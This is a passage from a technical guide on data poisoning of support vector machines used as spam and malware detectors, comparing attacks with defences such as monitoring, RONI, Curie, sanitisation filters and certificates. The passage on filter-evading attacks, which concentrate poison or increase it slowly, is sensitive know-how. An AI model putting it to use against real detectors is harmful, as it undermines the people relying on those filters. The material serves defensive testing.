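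The proof assumes that the attacker knows the entire training set, and it shows that a suitable replacement exists without giving a fast way to find it. Later work, including *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), looks for such attacks that run in polynomial time. Seeing all the data in advance also appears to help the attacker a great deal. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017), studies an attacker who has to alter examples as they arrive. If that attacker can tamper with about 10% of the examples, and the target's natural failure rate is 10%, the guaranteed increase is only about one percentage point. An attacker who knows all 10,000 examples in advance can raise the same failure rate to 99% by replacing 2.6% of them.

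Xu and colleagues found a similar link between natural failures and poisoning in neural networks. They trained 100 clean networks for 40 passes through the data each and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly during training. They then attacked the 50 most and 50 least consistently classified images in each of ten classes. For pictures of planes, the average success rate was 47% on the most consistent images and 94% on the least consistent.

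Adding more poison didn't remove the difference between easy and hard images. In a smaller test with ten images of each kind, raising the share of poison from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on hard images from 64% to only 73%. Attacks on the easy images succeeded 70% of the time with just 0.1% poison. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success on the hardest targets separately when judging an attack, and protecting the easiest targets first when defending.

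The trained network's confidence was a poor substitute for consistency. In one comparison, average confidence was above 99.8% for both groups, but the attack succeeded on 47% of one and 91% of the other. Yang and colleagues also found confident predictions that a few label flips could overturn. A tester shouldn't assume that a high SVM score makes a target safe, particularly since Rose and colleagues found that the surrounding data matter more than the clean loss.

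Consistency is also a limited predictor of attack success. Among 200 randomly chosen images from one class, its correlation with success was −0.51 for one attack but only −0.14 for another. On a harder data set with 200 classes, it didn't reliably predict success.

An SVM trained to its optimum has no comparable history of passes and random starting weights, but the tester can retrain it on many random samples of clean data and record how often each target gets the wrong label. This frequency estimates p in the formula above. If a target is never mislabelled in 300 retrainings, p is probably below 1%, but that is little reassurance because the budget in the formula grows very slowly as p shrinks. The frequency is more useful for sorting targets into groups before the trial. The tester can then report a success rate for each group and check whether the pattern found in neural networks holds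 for the SVM.

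## Testing defences against each attack

A tester would normally start with monitoring because it takes the fewest resources, then try methods that remove poison before training, and finally methods that limit the effect of any poison.

### Monitoring on trusted data

The owner keeps a set of labelled examples that no attacker could have tampered with. After each retraining, they measure accuracy, false positives and false negatives on this set before deploying the new SVM. This check is likely to detect a loss-maximising attack that causes many errors. If the set contains 1,000 benign examples and the usual false positive rate is 1%, the owner expects about 10 false positives. If the rate rises to 3%, there will be 30, about six standard deviations more than usual, and the owner can go back to the previous SVM.

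It helps to track hinge loss as well, since it can rise before any errors appear.

A patient attacker can keep each change small. Nelson tested this on a detector of unusual network traffic that retrained every week. When the attacker increased the poison by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more attacks within a few weeks. Slower growth took longer but was harder to notice. The detector wasn't an SVM, but any owner who compares each new model only with the last one can miss gradual poisoning in the same way. An error rate that rises by 0.2 percentage points a week rises by about 10 points in a year, so the owner should also compare each model with a fixed, clean baseline.

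Monitoring standard metrics will usually miss a point-targeted attack. The StingRay attack left the Drebin malware detector's F1 at 99% of its clean value, and Burkard and Lagesse proposed a separate metric because the standard ones weren't designed to detect such attacks. The owner can add important inputs to the trusted set and watch their scores. A falling score can give warning before the label changes, as in the earlier example with copies of the target. This works for a legitimate program that the detector must never block, but not for malware that the owner hasn't seen yet.

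### Reject On Negative Impact

Reject On Negative Impact tests each new example before the defender trains on it:

1. Draw several small training sets, each with a separate quiz set, from data the defender already trusts.
2. Train on each training set twice, once with the new example and once without it.
3. Count how many quiz examples of each class the classifier gets right in each case.
4. Reject the new example if it lowers either count much more than ordinary examples do.

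Nelson set the limit at three standard deviations below the median change caused by ordinary messages. He tested the method on SpamBayes using three pairs of sets, each pair with 100 training messages and 100 quiz messages. The method rejected every dictionary attack email. When emails from the strongest dictionary attack made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes correctly delivered 4.6% of legitimate mail without the defence and 95% with it.

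The defence let through most of the emails in the focused attack, which aims to block one chosen email. It rejected 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all the words. The table shows how often the target still reached the inbox.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target delivered, no defence | Target delivered, with defence |
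|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

According to Nelson, a dictionary attack email affects so many words that the damage shows up in any quiz set, while a focused attack email affects one future message that may not resemble anything in the quiz set. An attacker who guesses more words also disturbs more of the other mail, which is probably why the defence then catches more of the poison.

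Even without an attack, the defence rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, and the share of legitimate mail classified correctly fell from roughly 97% to 95%, although the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%. It requires several training runs for each new message. It may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which are the most important ones to train the filter on.

Poison points can also be hard to detect in an SVM because points that do great damage together may cause no errors individually, like the two malicious-labelled points in the six-point example. A defender who tests each point separately and counts only errors would accept both. Comparing hinge loss instead would expose them, and testing new examples in batches might too.

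### Filters based on distance or clustering

Other filters use an example's position instead of its effect on the classifier. Laishram and Phoha's filter, Curie, relies on the fact that a flipped label usually differs from the labels around it. It clusters the training data by features alone, then adds the label, multiplied by a weight ω, as an extra feature. For each example, it computes the average squared distance to others in the same cluster and removes examples whose average is unusually high.

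Suppose a cluster contains 95 malicious examples and 5 poison points labelled benign. About 96% of the other points in the cluster have a different label from a poison point, which adds 0.96ω² to the poison point's average. Only about 5% have a different label from a genuine example, which adds 0.05ω². With a large enough ω, the poison points stand out even though their features look normal.

Laishram and Phoha tested Curie against the gradient attack described earlier, on the linear SVM for the digits 0 and 1. With 5% poison, Curie raised accuracy from 85.1% to 99.0% and cut the false positive rate from 22.1% to 1.9%. On clean data, it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Part of the improvement may be an artefact, because Curie would also have removed any poison in the test folds.

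They conclude that Curie isn't very sensitive to ω. With 2% poison, accuracy was 99.2% for every value they tried from 1,000 to 5,000, but it fell to 91.7% at 10,000. That is worse than the 95.7% they measured with no filter, so the owner needs to check the setting on trusted data.

These results show that Curie can stop a loss-maximising attack that hides mislabelled points among the opposite class. They don't cover an attacker who knows about the filter. Such an attacker could place a tight group of poison points away from the clean data. If the group forms its own cluster, all its labels agree and the extra feature doesn't help the filter detect it. A point-targeted attacker could use StingRay's near-copies, which start as genuine benign examples and keep most of their features, so their labels probably agree with their neighbours'. In 2016, Laishram and Phoha knew of no attack that could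 both pass such a filter and poison the classifier.

### Attacks built to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built three such attacks on linear SVMs. They tested them against five filters, each of which removes the 5% of examples in each class that look most unusual by one measure:

- distance from the centre of the example's labelled class
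- distance from that centre along the line joining the two class centres (the slab filter)
- loss under an SVM trained on all the data
- distance from the few directions in which the data vary most
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

The attacker could add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data, which is 124 emails for the Enron spam data and 750 reviews for the IMDB data. Each poison point had to have whole-number word counts and stay within the limits of the first two filters. For two of the attacks, each point also needed a low loss under the classifier the attacker wanted the SVM to learn, so that the third filter would keep it. To pass the last two filters, the attacker placed the poison points close together so that they were one another's near neighbours.

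With the filters in place, the attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The table compares the attacks on Enron.

| Attack | Test error | Test error if the attacker hasn't seen the test data | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 18.3% | 10.9% | 17,000 seconds |
| Solving for points that produce a chosen classifier | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
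| Min-max with a chosen classifier | 23.7% | 19.0% | 1,700 seconds |

The first column of results is for an attacker who knows the test data, the clean training data and the training method. The second column is the fairer guide to ordinary loss-maximising attacks, and the damage there is still severe. Older attacks did much less damage because they ignored some of the filters. The earlier min-max attack, for instance, reached only 10% error against the loss filter, even after Koh and colleagues improved its handling of word counts.

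The filters worked in some conditions. The loss filter greatly reduced the damage when the defender used a different loss function or training procedure from the one the attacker expected. The attacks were also less effective on the MNIST 1 v 7 and Dogfish images. A simple attack that added label-flipped copies of real examples was much weaker than the other three, so a filter is more useful when attackers can corrupt labels but not features.

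Koh and colleagues also prove that an attacker poisoning a linear SVM never needs more than two distinct locations for the poison, one for each label, if the filter's limits are fixed and the allowed region for each label is convex. This is because, under hinge loss, a poison point inside the margin pulls on the SVM's weights in proportion to its feature values, so ten such points with the same label have the same total pull as ten copies of their average. The average is also inside the margin, and it lies in the allowed region because the region is convex.

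Concentrating the poison at two locations doesn't reduce the total weight the attacker needs, so the 124 emails might become 80 copies of one email and 44 of another. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can vary each copy slightly. The averaging argument doesn't extend to RBF kernels, where the average of two points in the kernel's feature space generally doesn't correspond to any input.

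The theorem covers any weights that poison can produce, so it applies to both attack goals. Koh and colleagues tested the attacks only on overall error, but they note that the first two attacks in the table also work for chosen inputs. The min-max attack does not, because it relies on training loss resembling test loss.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) suggest in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* that the slab filter may be highly effective overall. They studied logistic regression on a stream of examples and set the filter's limits using clean data that the attacker couldn't change. A tight enough limit on distance made some attacks impossible, but a loose one let a very simple attack succeed quickly. The filters worked well when the classes were far apart and the data had few features. On Enron, however, Koh and colleagues found that the slab filter reduced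 the error by only a few percentage points. The two findings are consistent if Enron, with 5,116 features and poorly separated classes, is one of the hard cases.

### Certificates for one input

Certificates are useful because filters can fail against attacks that nobody has tried yet. The min-max certificate bounds the average loss, so it can't protect a particular input. If the average hinge loss on 1,000 inputs is at most 0.01, the total is at most 10, and the SVM could still misclassify any ten inputs. A pointwise certificate proves that one input's label would stay the same under any attack within a stated budget.

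Pointwise certificates also limit a loss-maximising attack. If an SVM correctly classifies 90% of test inputs and each of those has a certificate for 20 poison points, no attack with 20 points can push accuracy on that test set below 90%. This limit may be pessimistic, because the attacker has to use the same poison points against every input. It also applies only to errors, not to hinge loss.

#### Algorithmic stability

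A training method is stable if changing one training example can change its output only slightly. *Provable stability defenses for targeted data poisoning* (Vijitbenjaronk, 2020) proposes stability as a sufficient condition for resisting point-targeted attacks. The thesis derives upper limits on how effective such attacks can be and reports experiments on MNIST 1 v 7 and a 2007 spam collection that support the theory.

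For an SVM without an offset, the earlier count bound is a certificate of this kind. In the example with an RBF kernel, C = 0.1 and a target score of 1.5, the bound guarantees the label against 14 added points, and an actual attack needed 16. Each flipped label counts as two added points, so the guarantee covers only 7 flips. The bound also covers removing points, so the owner can apply it to an SVM that may already be poisoned, which isn't possible with the min-max certificate. If that SVM gives the target a score of 1.5 and at most 14 of its training points are poison, an SVM trained without them would give the target the same label.

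An owner who would have chosen a low C anyway gets stability with no further loss of accuracy. Otherwise, the owner has to lower C, which may make the SVM less accurate. For a linear SVM on unscaled word counts, long documents make κ² very large, so the stability guarantee may be worthless at any useful C.

#### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi's method certifies a majority vote among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data, a design that Hanneke and colleagues also use. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, explain the guarantee for label flips. The defender assigns examples to parts without looking at their labels, so each flip can affect only one classifier. If 90 of 101 SVMs vote "malicious", 39 flips can at worst reduce the vote to 51 against 50, so the prediction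 stays the same. The guarantee can also cover inserted points if the defender assigns each example by a fixed calculation on its own features, because adding one then doesn't move the others.

The drawback is that each SVM learns from less data. Splitting the 13,007 MNIST images of 1 and 7 among 101 SVMs would leave each with about 129. In the 2012 digit experiments, clean SVMs trained on 100 images misclassified 2–5% of test images, compared with 1.2% for the SVM that Suya and colleagues trained on the full set of 1s and 7s. The comparison is only rough, because the 2012 range also covers other digit pairs and voting should recover some of the lost accuracy.

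The basic guarantee assumes that a single flip can change any classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues improve it by computing how many flips it takes to change each classifier's vote. Suppose three SVMs all vote "malicious", and changing their votes takes 4, 6 and 9 flips. The attacker has to change two votes to change the majority. The basic guarantee assumes two flips could do this, so it covers only one flip. The improved guarantee covers 9, because changing two votes takes at least 4 + 6 = 10 flips.

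On CIFAR-10, with the data divided into 10 parts, this method certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than the basic guarantee did with 1,000 parts. The classifiers tested were equivalent to very wide neural networks trained with a regression loss, so the figure may not carry over to SVMs. Still, the result suggests that an owner may not need to divide the data so finely.

#### Randomised smoothing

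Rosenfeld and colleagues' 2020 defence against label flips adds noise of its own. Imagine flipping each training label at random with probability q, training a classifier on the result, and repeating this many times. The smoothed classifier gives each input the label that most of those classifiers would choose. The defender doesn't have to train them all, because for a linear classifier fitted by least squares, Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate a lower bound p on the majority's share directly. An attacker's r flips can't change the result as long as

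r · (1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q) < −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

The left side measures how much the attacker's flips change the distribution of noisy labels. The right side is the smallest change that could turn a majority of p into a tie. When p is 99%, the guarantee covers 4 flips with q = 0.3 and 19 flips with q = 0.4.

More noise makes the attacker's flips harder to distinguish from the random ones, but it also makes the labels less informative. If q = 0.4 lowers p from 99% to 80%, the guarantee drops from 19 flips to 2, so the tester should compare p and clean accuracy at several values of q. The certificate is deterministic because p is calculated rather than estimated from a sample of training runs. However, the calculation doesn't carry over directly to an SVM's hinge loss, and the method covers changed labels but not inserted points.

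#### Exact certificates

All three of these methods can underestimate how many flips an input withstands. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact answer for an SVM with any kernel but no offset. Like the gradient attack, its method replaces training with the conditions that the SVM's optimal solution satisfies. It then adds a yes-or-no variable for each label, which produces a mixed-integer linear program that finds the lowest score the target can receive within the attacker's budget. If that score is still positive for a malicious target, no set of flips within the budget can make the SVM classify it as benign. If not, the solution shows which labels the attacker should flip.

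This avoids the main weakness of Gupta and colleagues' robustness r, which assumes that the classifier fits every label. A second version of the program covers a whole test set and finds the single set of flips that causes the most errors, so it certifies against a loss-maximising attacker who cares about errors, without assuming that separate attacks on separate targets could all happen together.

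The method is slow, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that it is practical only for a few hundred training examples. They show that the calculation can take polynomial time under certain conditions, and a very low C gives a simple example. If C times the sum of |K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| over all training examples j is at most 1 for every training example i, each example keeps its maximum weight C, whatever labels the attacker sets. The target's score is then a simple sum, and flipping the label of xᵢ changes it by 2C|K(xᵢ, xₜ)|. To find the fewest flips needed, the tester takes the examples that support the target's current label and adds up their effects, largest first, until the total is enough to change the score's sign.

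The earlier example with C = 0.1 meets this condition. The target has a score of 1.5 and 25 malicious neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.6, so each flip lowers the score by 0.12. Twelve flips leave the score at 0.06, and the thirteenth changes the label. The exact number of safe flips is therefore 12, compared with 7 from the stability bound.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a general framework for exact certificates under a broad class of poisoning attacks. It also notes that certificates which treat a neural network as a kernel method are exact only for infinitely wide networks. This limitation doesn't affect an ordinary SVM, which is itself a kernel method. A more common problem is that the certificate of Sabanayagam and colleagues leaves out the offset, which many SVMs have.

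### What lowering C buys and what it costs

Lowering C is most clearly useful against point-targeted attacks, at least until the target's own score starts to fall in proportion, as described earlier.

The evidence is mixed on whether a low C protects an SVM against loss-maximising attacks. Cinà and colleagues found SVMs less robust at C = 100 than at C = 1, and Demontis and colleagues also found weakly regularised classifiers easier to attack. But on Enron, Koh and colleagues found that lowering C generally raised the error under attack when the defender filtered points by their distance from the class centres. Their values correspond to a C between about 0.00027 and 0.027. They suggest that an SVM with such a low C can't fit both the poison and the clean data, so it makes more errors on the clean data. The studies in which a low C helped used small sets of images and no filter, which may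 explain the difference.

Lowering C can make the attack more effective if training doesn't penalise the offset. In the six-point example, one malicious-labelled point at −4 causes no errors at C = 1, but at C = 0.01 it makes the SVM flag all three benign examples. The feature's weight is then so small that the offset decides every label, and the SVM assigns every example to the majority class. With three clean examples in each class, one poison point creates a majority. If training penalises the offset like the other weights, one such point causes no errors at C = 0.01, and it takes three to make the SVM flag every benign example.

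Lowering C can also reduce clean accuracy mainly for one class. In the earlier version of the six-point example with twice as many benign examples, an SVM with an unpenalised offset makes no errors at C = 1 or C = 0.035, but at C = 0.01 it misses all three malicious examples without any poison. In data that are 99% benign, an SVM that failed this way would still be 99% accurate, so the owner should check the false negative rate before accepting a lower C. Using a higher C for the malicious class can restore detection, but it gives the same extra weight to poison labelled malicious.
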